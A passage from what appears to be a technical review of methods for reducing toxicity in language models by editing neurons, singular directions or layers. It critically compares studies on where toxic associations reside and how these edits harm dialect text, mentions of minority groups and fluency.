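The number of features in the autoencoder also matters. When Goyal and colleagues switched to a Gemma autoencoder with about 65,000 features, toxicity after steering was 0.062 higher on average. In larger autoencoders, one broad feature tends to split into several narrow ones, so removing the best single feature removes less of the concept. Steering with the sum of all the toxic features in the layer reduced the difference to 0.01. Even though training had pushed each feature to represent a single concept, several directions together described the toxic part of the model better than one did.

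### Decomposing the output matrix

EigenShift, the method that Shaik and colleagues propose in place of AurA, takes its directions from the output matrix E. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a product

E = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns v_i of V are orthogonal directions in the residual stream. For each direction, the matching column of U describes its effect on the score of every token, and the singular value σ_i on the diagonal of Σ measures the strength of that effect. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 such directions. Shaik and colleagues interpret them as the basic choices a model makes when it picks a word, such as whether to be rude.

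To find the toxic ones, they compute a difference for each direction, where x is the final residual stream:

Δ_i = average of v_i·x before toxic tokens − average of v_i·x before harmless tokens

They rank the directions by Δ_i and select the top 0.1% to 10%, which would be 4 to about 410 directions in Llama 2. They then multiply the singular values of these directions by a factor α below 1 and rebuild the matrix.

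The edit turns out to be a close relative of ProFS. If P is built from the selected directions, the new matrix is

E_new = E (I − (1 − α) P)

Setting α = 0 removes the selected directions from the final residual stream, and setting α = 0.5 halves them. Because the edit acts after the last layer, it also reduces what attention has added along these directions, which ProFS and GLOSS miss. However, it leaves all earlier processing unchanged. In models that use one matrix for both input and output, a developer would have to keep an unedited copy for the input.

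EigenShift can choose only from a fixed set of directions that depends on the whole vocabulary, whereas ProFS derives its directions from toxic text. This is a weakness of EigenShift, because there is no particular reason for any of its directions to align with toxicity. Weakening a direction that is only partly toxic will also affect the harmless words that depend on it. The published ranking is also flawed, because flipping the signs of both u_i and v_i leaves E unchanged but reverses the sign of Δ_i. Ranking from highest to lowest can therefore miss directions that separate toxic and harmless text as well as the top-ranked ones do. Ranking by the absolute value of Δ_i would avoid this.

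Shaik and colleagues combine toxicity and perplexity into a single score. If T is the proportional reduction in toxicity and P the proportional change in perplexity (here a number, not the matrix above), the score is the harmonic mean of T and Q:

score = 2TQ / (T + Q), with Q = 1 / (1 + |P|)

A method scores well only if it does well on both. EigenShift scores higher than AurA in Llama 2 7B (60% to 44%) and Mistral-7B (58% to 45%), and the two are within two points of each other in GPT-2 XL and Falcon-7B. In MPT-7B, the published score favours AurA, 94% to 88%, but it is based on a toxicity reduction of 99.75%. The toxicity figures show a drop from 11.13% to 2.83%, which is a reduction of 75% and would give AurA a score of 81%.

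EigenShift would then come first in all five models, though its largest lead depends on the unusually high perplexity that Shaik and colleagues measured for AurA in Llama 2. If AurA had raised perplexity by a third, as Suau and colleagues found, it would score 71%, more than EigenShift.

They claim more broadly that interventions on single neurons are brittle. Their most dramatic evidence is a run that set the "expert" neurons of Llama 2 to zero, which cut toxicity to 0% but raised perplexity from 6.23 to about 43,500. They presumably zeroed every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5, which in Llama-3.1 would be nearly a fifth of them. When Suau and colleagues zeroed a limited number of neurons in Llama 2, perplexity rose only to 7.92. The jump in perplexity is therefore a good argument against zeroing a large part of a network at once, but not against intervening on individual neurons.

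Most neurons are poor detectors of toxicity in both Chinese and English, but this does not show that their behaviour is unstable. To test that, one would have to check whether the same neurons stay linked to toxicity across different contexts.

In one published example, a model was asked to continue "The alleged ringleader of a" before and after editing with EigenShift. The unedited model wrote a sentence about men accused of rape, and the edited model wrote almost the same sentence about men accused of assault. Shaik and colleagues count this as a success because the sentence stays coherent and loses the harsh word. However, the original reads like a crime report and contains no abusive language, and the new version describes a different crime.

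## Which layers hold toxic associations

Removing a toxic direction or editing a feed-forward layer requires choosing which layers to change, but researchers disagree about which layers hold toxicity. *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models* (Das, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) places it in the first six of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places it near the end of three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Other papers place it around the middle, or at a different depth in each model.

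| Source | Year | Model | Test | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2024 | GPT-2 medium (24 layers) | Value vectors closest to a toxicity probe | 12 to 19 |
| Duan and colleagues | 2026 | Qwen3-0.6B-Base (28 layers) | Main direction separating toxic from harmless text promotes obscenities | 7, 21 and 22, but not 0, 12 or 27 |
| Beniwal and Singh | 2026 | TinyLlama-1.1B (22 layers) | Gradient is larger on toxic than on neutral text | 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
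| Beniwal and Singh | 2026 | Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | The same | 19 to 23 |
| Das and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | Restoring the layer after damage to the prompt brings back a toxic word | First six |
| Dong and colleagues | 2025 | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B | Internal states for safe and unsafe answers are furthest apart | 28 of 32, 31 of 32, 27 of 28 |

Differences between models probably explain some of this disagreement, but results differed even between GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 XL, which belong to the same family. The tests also measure different things.

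### Layers that promote toxic words

Lee and colleagues used the logit lens on GPT-2 medium and found that an obscenity gained most of its probability in the feed-forward layers. This is good evidence about which kind of layer is involved, but the test covers only one word.

A plot of probabilities is weaker evidence about depth, because equal increases in a word's score can change its probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to the score raises a probability of 0.1% to 0.7%, but a probability of 30% to 76%. An early layer that starts to raise an obscenity's score can therefore be almost invisible on the plot, while a later layer that adds the same amount appears responsible for the whole increase.

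The seven toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues list for GPT-2 medium are all in layers 12 to 19. Their test probably favours later layers, because they trained the probe on the last layer's residual stream. The probe is most likely to match neurons whose value vectors represent toxicity the way the stream does near the end. An early neuron could write something that later layers turn into an insult, even if its value vector doesn't resemble the probe.

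Duan and colleagues used a test that doesn't depend on the last layer. They extracted the main toxic direction from each layer of Qwen3-0.6B-Base, as in the first step of GLOSS, and read the word list for each direction. They conclude that the middle layers express toxicity but the lowest and highest layers do not.

The published examples fit this only roughly. Layers 7, 21 and 22 have obscenities at the top of their lists, but layer 12, which is closer to the middle, has "ratified" and fragments such as "municip" and "internation". Layer 27, the last, has "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "Historic". One might expect formal words like these at the polite end of a direction that runs from polite to obscene. Since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, the bottom of those two lists might contain obscenities. Without seeing both ends, we can't tell whether these two layers lack a toxic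 direction or have one that points the other way.

Some neighbouring layers, such as layers 20 and 21 of Qwen3, share nearly the same toxic direction, so it makes little sense to attribute the association to only one of them.

### Layers where toxic and harmless text differ

Dong and colleagues look for the layer at which a safe and an unsafe answer produce the most different internal states. They take this test from an earlier editing method called DINM. If h_l is the residual stream after layer l, the toxic layer is the one with the largest

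‖h_l(safe) − h_l(unsafe)‖

"Toxic" here describes unsafe answers to adversarial requests, including polite instructions for a crime. The maximum was usually in layer 28 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, layer 31 of Mistral-7B and layer 27 of Qwen2-7B.

The distance between the residual-stream vectors of almost any two texts is likely to peak in a late layer. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so these vectors tend to get longer with depth, and the distances between them grow too. For example, two vectors of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 4.5 apart. If both grow to length 100 and their cosine similarity rises to 0.95, they are 32 apart, although they now point in more similar directions. A useful control would measure the distance between harmless answers on different subjects. If that distance also peaked in layer 28, the test would provide little information about safety.

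As the model writes, DSCD applies the logit lens to the chosen layer and combines the resulting word probabilities with those from two other layers. It then makes the words that this combination favours less likely in the final prediction. With the toxic layer fixed at 28, the average share of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers that a classifier judged safe rose from 57.5% to 62.1% on SafeEdit, a set of adversarial requests. Finding the layer afresh for each request raised it to 65.9%. Because DSCD also relies on two other layers, its success is only indirect evidence that unsafe answers come from layer 28.

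Beniwal and Singh ranked the layers of each model with both of their methods. Meow2X, which compares average activations, scored feed-forward layers 1 to 5 highest in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and scores rose again in the last layers. TRNE, which compares gradients, selected early layers in TinyLlama but layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B. They write in the abstract that toxicity is disproportionately in early feed-forward layers, but their Llama result doesn't fit this. They conclude elsewhere in the paper that the location varies with the architecture, which fits the data better.

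TRNE's scores, like Meow2X's, are raw differences, so layers with larger gradients tend to score higher. Dividing each layer's scores by its typical gradient size could change the ranking.

### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

The tests above compare what a model does with different texts. Causal tracing instead damages a prompt and checks which layers can repair the prediction. Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to find where a model stores facts, and Das and colleagues adapted it to toxicity. It takes three runs:

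1. Run the model on the prompt and record every internal state, along with the probability p_clean of the toxic next word.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of part of the prompt. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The probability of the toxic word changes to p_noisy.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one position and layer, put back the state from the clean run. The probability becomes p_restored.

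The indirect effect of that position and layer is

p_restored − p_noisy

If the three probabilities are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.25, restoring the state recovers 0.15 of the 0.30 that the noise removed. Averaging the recovered amount over many prompts gives each layer's average indirect effect.

To locate a fact in a model, researchers add noise to the fact's subject, such as "The Space Needle". A prompt that leads to an insult has no comparable subject, so Das and colleagues split each prompt into phrases, scored each phrase's toxicity with Perspective, and added noise to the most toxic one. In their published example, "if you grab a woman by the", that phrase was "grab a woman". They also tried adding noise to other parts, including the whole prompt and its last phrase, but chose the most toxic phrase because they found it the most intuitive option.

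The experiment used about 1,298 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that scored below 0.5 for toxicity but whose continuations by GPT-2 XL scored above 0.5 on average. In the published example, restoring feed-forward layers had the largest effect in the first eight layers. Across all the prompts, the effect was usually largest in the first six layers.

This shows that the early layers matter for how the model processes the phrase, but not that they store an association between the phrase and an obscenity. The noise enters at the embeddings, and restoring an early state undoes some of the damage before it spreads. Early feed-forward layers also help assemble words from their pieces, as Kaplan and colleagues found in Llama2-7B, and a model that can't recognise "grab" and "woman" can't predict a particular continuation. Tracing a harmless continuation of the same prompts would help separate the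 two explanations. If the early layers mattered just as much there, their role would be to process the words rather than to store toxic associations.

The location is also less precise than "the first six layers" suggests, because Das and colleagues restored feed-forward layers ten at a time in the published example. A result centred on layer 5 therefore involves roughly layers 0 to 9.

### Editing the traced layers

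If the first six layers store the toxic associations, changing those layers should work better than changing others. Das and colleagues tested this with MEMIT, a method for rewriting facts. MEMIT changes feed-forward weights with nearly the same formula as SafeLLM, so that a layer gives a new output for the toxic phrase and keeps its other outputs about the same. To find the new output, MEMIT searches for a vector that makes a chosen replacement word likely when added to the residual stream at the last edited layer. It then divides the change among the edited layers.

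Das and colleagues tried replacing the toxic continuation with a standard refusal and with the first word of a harmless continuation by ChatGPT. Each cell shows the share of continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, then perplexity on the adversarial prompts. For unedited GPT-2 XL, these are 62.86% and 78.19.

| Layers edited | Replacement: refusal | Replacement: harmless word |
|---|---|---|
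| One random layer (average) | 47.5% / 88.1 | 58.2% / 90.3 |
| One traced layer | 56.2% / 88.6 | 59.2% / 86.3 |
| Several random layers | 28.6% / 106.1 | 45.8% / 129.0 |
| Several random layers from the first 15 | 37.4% / 133.0 | 57.7% / 133.0 |
| Several traced layers | 53.4% / 105.6 | 57.4% / 98.9 |

Editing several random layers reduced toxicity the most, from 62.86% to 28.61%. It also raised perplexity from 78.19 to 106.06, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 1.3% to 0.9%. Editing the layers chosen by causal tracing raised perplexity just as much but lowered toxicity by only 9 points, compared with 34. This is evidence against using causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. Das and colleagues note that Hase and colleagues found something similar for facts in 2023.

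Part of the advantage of random layers is spurious, however. One model with random edits kept writing about "provocative prompts", a phrase from the refusal it had learned. Such text gets a low toxicity score but is useless. On a subset of 100 prompts, GPT-3.5 gave the continuations an average coherence score of 2.73 after random edits, 3.19 after edits to random early layers and 3.29 after edits to the traced layers. Perplexity, which isn't measured on the model's own writing, showed little of this difference.

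### Deleting instead of replacing

Das and colleagues also tried to delete the toxic continuation without supplying a replacement. Here they searched for a change δ to the residual stream that minimises

average of log p(toxic word | prompt, δ) + λ D

where D measures how much δ changes the model's predictions on a standard set of prompts, and λ sets how heavily to penalise such changes. They compared deletion with replacement by a refusal on about 100 random prompts, with ten continuations each:

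| Method | Layers | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | Random, from the first 15 | 27.3% | 133.0 | 3.19 |
| Replace | Traced | 31.3% | 105.6 | 3.29 |
| Delete | Random, from the first 15 | 19.4% | 125.9 | 3.69 |
| Delete | Traced | 22.3% | 102.4 | 3.82 |

Das and colleagues found that deletion did better than replacement on all three measures, whichever layers they changed. Deletion in the traced layers left slightly more toxicity than deletion in random early layers, but it damaged perplexity much less. When they varied λ, deletion gave the better balance in the traced layers, while replacement did so in random early layers. They conclude that tracing is useful for deletion.

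The evidence for this is fairly thin. The table compares the traced layers only with other early layers, although changing random layers from the whole network had reduced toxicity most in the larger experiment. The results also differed between prompt sets: replacement in the traced layers left 31.3% of continuations toxic on the 100 prompts and 53.4% on the full set. The 22.3% after deletion therefore can't be compared with the 62.86% for the unedited model. Das and colleagues also didn't test whether any of the changes work on prompts other than the ones used to make them.

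### How the different answers can fit together

One layer of a model may detect an insulting phrase, others may make insults more likely, and edits may work well in yet others. The tests could then identify different layers even in a single model.

In a hypothetical 48-layer model, layer 2 recognises an insulting phrase and adds a vector a of length 1 to the residual stream. The word list for a contains no obscenities. Each of the twenty layers from 20 to 39 responds to a by adding a vector of length 1, at right angles to a, that promotes the same obscenity. Nothing else in the model promotes or suppresses that obscenity.

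| Test | Layers selected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | 20 to 39 | Only their vectors have obscenities in their word lists |
| Causal tracing, ten layers at a time | Around 2 | Restoring layer 2 revives all twenty later layers, but restoring ten of those revives only half the push |
| Distance between internal states | 39 and later | The distance grows from 1 to √(1² + 20²), or about 20 |
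| Trying out edits | Possibly any | Even layer 45 could cancel the obscenity by adding a vector of length 20 in the opposite direction |

The last row may explain why random layers worked in GPT-2 XL. MEMIT writes a new response to the toxic phrase into the residual stream without finding or repairing the weights that produced the old one. This can work well even in a layer that played no part in producing the original insult.

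The example is simpler than a real model and shows only that the findings are compatible. Testing the explanation would require running all the tests on one model with the same toxic text. Until then, a developer can choose layers by trial. Duan and colleagues did this for GLOSS in Qwen3-14B-base by varying the first layer from which they removed the toxic subspace. Starting in the early layers reduced toxicity the most but made perplexity much worse, presumably because every later layer received an altered stream. Starting between layers 8 and 16 still reduced toxicity well and harmed perplexity much less.

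### Attention layers

Attention could carry a signal about an insult in the prompt to the position where the model generates its answer. In Das and colleagues' traced example, restoring ten attention layers raised the probability of the toxic word to about 0.2 at best, compared with about 0.25 for ten feed-forward layers. The difference is small for a paper that focuses on feed-forward layers, though it comes from only one prompt.

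Beniwal and Singh found that the attention layers most associated with toxicity are at about the same depth as the feed-forward ones. TRNE selected attention layers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 in TinyLlama and 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B. In Gemma-2-2B, Meow2X scored attention layers higher than feed-forward layers near the end of the model.

Editing feed-forward layers lowered the share of outputs that PolyGuard labelled unsafe, by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama-3.2-3B. Editing attention layers raised that share by 4.6 and 3.6 points respectively. Beniwal and Singh take this as a sign that feed-forward layers encode toxic associations more directly. But the attention edits improved safety as measured by Llama Guard. Since PolyGuard penalises refusals, those edits may have made the models refuse more often without making them more abusive.

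These experiments change whole attention layers, so they can't identify a toxic head. But intervening on heads can reduce toxicity. Toxification Reversal, which steers them, did almost as well as ProFS in GPT-2 medium. As with MEMIT, a successful intervention on one part of the model doesn't prove that the toxicity came from that part.

### Neurons that promote toxic words in several languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found that some neurons in mGPT hold toxic associations for several languages. mGPT is a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers of 8,192 neurons each.

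They trained a toxicity probe on English comments and took the 100 value vectors closest to it. Of the corresponding neurons, they kept only those whose average activation was positive while the model continued toxic English prompts, which left 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons. Besides the usual comparison with a probe, this method checks that each neuron fires.

Many of the word lists mix languages. The list for neuron 5723 in layer 14 contains sexual terms in English, Spanish, Russian, German and Italian, among others. Neuron 2337 in layer 13 promotes words about propaganda, fraud and corruption in several languages. But Li and colleagues could not assign a toxic theme to 16 of the 36 neurons, so similarity to a probe is an imperfect guide to toxicity in this model too. Some of those 16 neurons' lists consist of capital letters or word endings.

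Of the 36 neurons, 27 are in layers 8 to 18, whereas an even spread over the 24 layers would put 16 or 17 there. This roughly matches the pattern in GPT-2 medium, but early layers can evidently have readable toxic value vectors too. For example, neuron 5794 in layer 3 promotes sexual terms in English, Arabic and Russian.

Li and colleagues tested whether the neurons affect what mGPT writes by adding a constant to their activations. Adding 5 to the activations of four neurons with sexual word lists turned continuations of "I want to" from harmless to explicit in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. Lowering the activations of all 36 neurons reduced average toxicity across 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. This is strong evidence that the neurons can control toxicity in all these languages. But lowering the activations, like subtracting a large multiple of a value vector, can remove more than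 the neurons normally add.

The same neurons may help explain why safety training in one language carries over to others. Li and colleagues trained mGPT with DPO on English text alone. Across the 17 languages, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. The average activations of the 36 neurons also fell in every language.

They attribute the transfer to suppression of these neurons. But toxic neurons accounted for only about a quarter of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, so Yang and colleagues' patching experiment would be worth repeating in mGPT for each language.

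The transfer also depended on how similarly the model represents each language and English. Li and colleagues measured this with 200 toxic prompts in every language by counting how often a prompt's vector was closest to that of its English translation. In mGPT, this rate had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage reduction in toxicity. The correlations for two sizes of BLOOM and for Llama 2 7B were between 0.59 and 0.78.

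Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least in mGPT. They also have the least text in its training data, which may have left their representations poorly aligned with English. If a Korean prompt produces a different residual stream from its English translation, English training may do little to change how the toxic neurons respond to the Korean prompt.

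## What the edits miss and what they damage

Researchers mostly recognise toxic neurons and directions by the words they promote. But people can insult or threaten someone in ordinary words, and they can use offensive words without harming anyone. An edit that suppresses offensive words can therefore miss toxic text and damage harmless text.

### Toxic text without offensive words

Stereotypes are the clearest case of harm without offensive words. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) gives this example: "The vast majority of [group] are poor because they don't value education." No list of banned words would include any word in that sentence, so suppressing obscenities does nothing to prevent it. Suppression may even make the sentence slightly more likely, because softmax shifts probability from obscenities to other words.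 Suppose a model gives obscenities a total probability of 1% at each position, and an edit cuts this to 0.05%. If all other words gain in proportion, each becomes about 1% more likely, and a twelve-word sentence becomes about 12% more likely. Threats can also avoid offensive words, which is why the word filter barely reduced them in GPT-2 medium.

Edits inside the network can do more than a filter, because later layers respond to the altered residual stream. But the methods for choosing what to edit favour offensive words. GLOSS ranks directions using a list of banned words. Goyal and colleagues chose autoencoder features by their response to profanity, and they acknowledge that this may miss features for context-dependent toxicity. Toxicity probes can have a milder form of the same problem. If most toxic comments in the training data contain swear words, a probe can classify them correctly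 from those words alone, so training does little to make it sensitive to anything else.

### Tests on implicit toxicity

Researchers call this kind of text implicit toxicity. ToxiGen, a common source of test prompts, contains 274,000 machine-generated statements about 13 minority groups and was designed to avoid slurs and profanity.

Surana and colleagues used ToxiGen to test DExperts on GPT-2 small. DExperts favours words that are more likely under a model trained on harmless comments than under one trained on toxic comments. With DExperts, every continuation of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts scored below 0.5 on Perspective, compared with 98.5% of continuations of ToxiGen prompts. Surana and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is brittle. The gap is small, though, and the ToxiGen continuations could be 30 tokens long instead of 20, which gave toxic text more chance to appear.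 More importantly, a polite stereotype can score below 0.5, so the true share of harmless continuations may be well under 98.5%.

*CausalDetox* (2026) intervenes on attention heads instead of neurons. The table shows some of its results on ToxiGen and Implicit Hate, another test set for indirect hate speech. Higher fluency scores are better.

| Model | Test set | Heads changed | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
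|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ToxiGen | 18 | 5 | 0.238 | 12.9 | 1.83 |
| Llama-3-8B | ToxiGen | 72 | 10 | 0.103 | 21.0 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-8B | Implicit Hate | 18 | 5 | 0.263 | 13.3 | 1.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Implicit Hate | 72 | 10 | 0.099 | 78.0 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B | Implicit Hate | 18 | 2 | 0.179 | 12.6 | 1.51 |
| Mistral-7B | Implicit Hate | 18 | 5 | 0.109 | 38.5 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna-7B | Implicit Hate | 10 | 5 | 0.183 | 15.3 | 1.54 |
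| Vicuna-7B | Implicit Hate | 10 | 10 | 0.125 | 16.2 | 1.63 |

Stronger interventions reduced implicit toxicity in all three models. They also ruined much of the text from Llama and Mistral, so part of the improvement there may come from meaningless sentences. Vicuna became less toxic and stayed fluent, which suggests that the damage isn't inevitable.

A third approach changes the training. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each token in the training data contributes to toxic output, then trains the model to give the most influential tokens, up to 2% of the data, a low probability. The paper reports up to ten times less explicit and implicit toxicity than with ordinary training, and up to three times less than with methods such as DPO. The method also did better than filtering the training data with a dictionary, which supports choosing what to suppress by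 its effect on the model rather than by how offensive it looks.

None of these three methods edits feed-forward neurons. The main experiments on toxic neurons used RealToxicityPrompts and scorers that react strongly to swear words, so they provide little evidence about stereotypes expressed in polite language.

### Harmless uses of offensive words

Surana and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks "kill" also blocks a discussion of "killing cancer cells". A permanent edit to a neuron or direction has a similar weakness because it lowers a word's score in both threats and medical reports, although the rest of the network can still raise the score more in one context than in the other. Journalists who quote an abusive message and moderators who explain why they removed a comment need words that these edits suppress. In one published EigenShift example, the edit changed the crime in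 a news report.

Goyal and colleagues checked whether steering had erased a model's knowledge of offensive language. They asked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B about the history of a swear word and why racial slurs are harmful, with and without steering at the tokens where a toxic feature fired. The answers were similar, except that the steered model censored or garbled some of the offensive words. Goyal and colleagues call this the ideal outcome, and it probably is for a general chatbot, but a dictionary editor or a moderator may need the exact word. Goyal and colleagues judged the answers by reading them and report no measured error rate.

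Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge, because the same word can be an insult from an outsider and a friendly greeting within a group. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, argue that a language model has no identity and so can't safely use a reclaimed slur as a member of the group might. They add that this would be the wrong approach for some applications. These seem to include transcribing interviews and writing dialogue for novels.

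### Dialect and the names of minority groups

In 2021, two groups showed that detoxification could make language models worse at text by or about minorities. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium and measured its perplexity on non-toxic tweets. Some tweets were in African-American English and others were their equivalents in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, so differences in subject matter can't explain the results. Another set mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

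PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal states during generation, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-Aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. GeDi combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at GeDi's strongest setting.

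Crowdworkers who compared continuations of 100 prompts also rated the detoxified models' text lower on topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in African-American English. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labels in the training data. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of these groups appear unusually often in toxic examples. A method trained on such labels learns to avoid the dialect and the names as well as the abuse.

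Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind found a similar pattern when they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on filtered web text. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but filtering made predictions worse for text about women. Filtering also worsened predictions more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for text in African-American English than for text in White-Aligned English.

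Newer models still handle the dialect poorly, even without a toxicity edit. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models a text in African-American English and a choice between continuations in the dialect and in standard English. Even after the researchers steered the models' activations to correct the bias, the models chose the dialect continuation only 50.1–66.2% of the time. Steering helped more than fine-tuning, and the researchers found no damage to unrelated abilities in their tests. The results show that changing activations can reduce dialect bias as well as increase it, but they don't show that detoxification caused the bias.

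It is not yet known whether the neuron edits have the same side effects. They might, because they rely on similar labels. Xu and colleagues trained their methods on comments from a Jigsaw dataset, Lee and colleagues trained their probe on Jigsaw comments, and AurA uses Jigsaw comments to score neurons. The third toxic direction that Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2 contained words for women's bodies and "girlfriends", so removing it might affect harmless text about women. Running the paired tweets through a model before and after such an edit would be an easy way to check for these side effects.

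### Why perplexity and fluency can miss the damage

Xu and colleagues found the damage because they measured perplexity on the affected text. Most papers on toxic neurons measure it on Wikipedia articles, which presumably contain little slang, dialect or quoted abuse. Suppose an edit makes one word in every thousand a hundred times less likely and leaves the rest unchanged. The logarithm of perplexity rises by ln(100) / 1,000, or 0.0046, so a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.05. A reader would see no damage in that result, although the model has almost stopped producing those words.

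Even perplexity on the right text can be misleading. Welbl and colleagues demonstrate this for a filter that discards some of a model's finished texts. If p(x) is the original probability of a text x, and a(x) is the probability that the filter accepts it, the filtered model writes the text with probability

p_new(x) = p(x) a(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance rate. Since Z is at most 1, p_new(x) is at least ε p(x), where ε is the lowest acceptance rate for any text. For a text of n tokens, the logarithm of perplexity therefore rises by at most

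−ln(ε) / n

A badly biased filter might reject 99% of all texts about actresses. For a text of 100 tokens, log-perplexity would rise by at most ln(100) / 100 = 0.046, so a perplexity of 10 would become at most 10.5. The model would hardly ever write about actresses any more, but its perplexity on text about them would barely change. According to Welbl and colleagues, a large gap in this measure can demonstrate bias, but a small gap doesn't rule it out. The proof covers filters and not neuron edits, where the changes are harder to bound.

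Editing can also reduce a model's output to repetition, which still gets a good toxicity score. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that change model weights, DINM and FT-M, on requests such as how to hack a cash machine. Models edited with DINM gave almost no unsafe answers to 50 such requests, but Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost nothing except repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car." Only Qwen2-7B showed no noticeable repetition after editing with DINM, and it did repeat itself after editing with FT-M.

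Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification. They found that smaller changes to the weights caused less repetition but left more unsafe answers, so they propose counting both as failures. An empty answer should arguably count as well. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which uses rewritten training data, reports that the detoxified GPT-2 XL sometimes ends its answer before writing a word. Perplexity on Wikipedia text wouldn't reveal repetition or empty answers that appear only after toxic prompts. Repetition might even improve perplexity on the model's own output, because repeated text is easy to predict.

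The same experiments compared nine languages. DINM worked consistently across them only in Qwen2-7B. In the other models, it did much worse in languages with little training data, such as Bengali and Hindi, and some edits made a model less safe. Testing only in English would not have revealed these problems.

### Scorers with the same blind spots

If a scorer relies on the same words as the edit, it will overstate the edit's effect. Suppose a model writes 100 continuations, of which 40 are abusive and contain swear words, 20 are abusive but politely worded, and 40 are harmless. A scorer that detects only swear words reports 40% toxicity. An edit then removes the swear words from 30 continuations. Half of these become harmless, and the other half make the same attack in milder words. The reported toxicity falls to 10%, a reduction of 75%, but the number of abusive continuations falls only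 from 60 to 45, a reduction of 25%.

Real scorers are better than this, but they still struggle with implicit toxicity. For *Critical Perspectives* (2023), Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins built a benchmark of difficult examples and found serious shortcomings in Perspective across several categories of toxic language. According to the survey *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), several classifiers also struggled with text from the system used to generate adversarial examples for ToxiGen. Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes such judges as prone to bias when a text mentions demographic groups, and inconsistent on implicit hate speech.

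Scorers can also rate harmless text as toxic. Welbl and colleagues had people rate continuations that scored above 0.75 on Perspective. After strong detoxification, the raters judged most of these harmless. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who lowered this model's scores further could remove many harmless mentions of gay people.

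Dialect had a similar effect. When Welbl and colleagues gave this model prompts in African-American English, Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 22% of prompts, compared with 14% for White-Aligned English. Human raters found no clear difference in toxicity between the continuations for the two dialects.

*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) assesses Perspective more favourably. It cites tests in which Jigsaw swapped identity terms in toxic and harmless sentences. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.96 and 1.0 for every English term, which the paper takes as evidence that Perspective is unbiased. But if the area is calculated separately for each term, it shows only whether toxic sentences score higher than harmless ones with the same term. Suppose harmless sentences score 0.2 with one term and 0.6 with another, while toxic sentences score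 0.9 with both. The area is 1 for both terms, but a cut-off of 0.5 would label every harmless sentence with the second term as toxic. The tests also don't cover dialect.

### Recognising toxic text

A model that has become worse at recognising abuse is less useful to moderators. It may also be worse at checking its own answers, which Self-Examination and self-debiasing require it to do.

Welbl and colleagues measured this by training a toxicity classifier on their model's internal states. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts it flags, was 0.78 for the standard model and 0.73 for the model trained on heavily filtered data. This loss is modest, but it comes from filtering toxic text out of the training data, so editing a finished model could have a smaller or larger effect.

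The evidence on whether neuron edits weaken a model's ability to recognise toxicity is indirect. AurA raised perplexity far more on toxic comments than on harmless text, but a model can be unlikely to write an insult and still recognise one. Goyal and colleagues tested whether Gemma could talk about slurs, not whether it could tell abusive comments from harmless ones. Removing a toxic subspace could do more harm in principle. If a probe detects toxicity along a removed direction, the edited feed-forward layers no longer contribute to its result, although attention and the token embeddings still can. One could measure the loss by training a new probe on the edited model and by asking the model to label the same comments before and after the edit.

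Coalson and colleagues report that models trained with IF-GUIDE don't represent toxicity in any layer. They regard this as an advantage because an attacker has nothing to reactivate, but it might be a drawback for a moderation tool.

### ToxEdit

One way to limit the damage is to apply an edit only when the model is processing something toxic. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, propose a method of this kind called ToxEdit. It keeps the original second matrix W of one feed-forward layer and adds an edited copy, W\*. A detector chooses between them:

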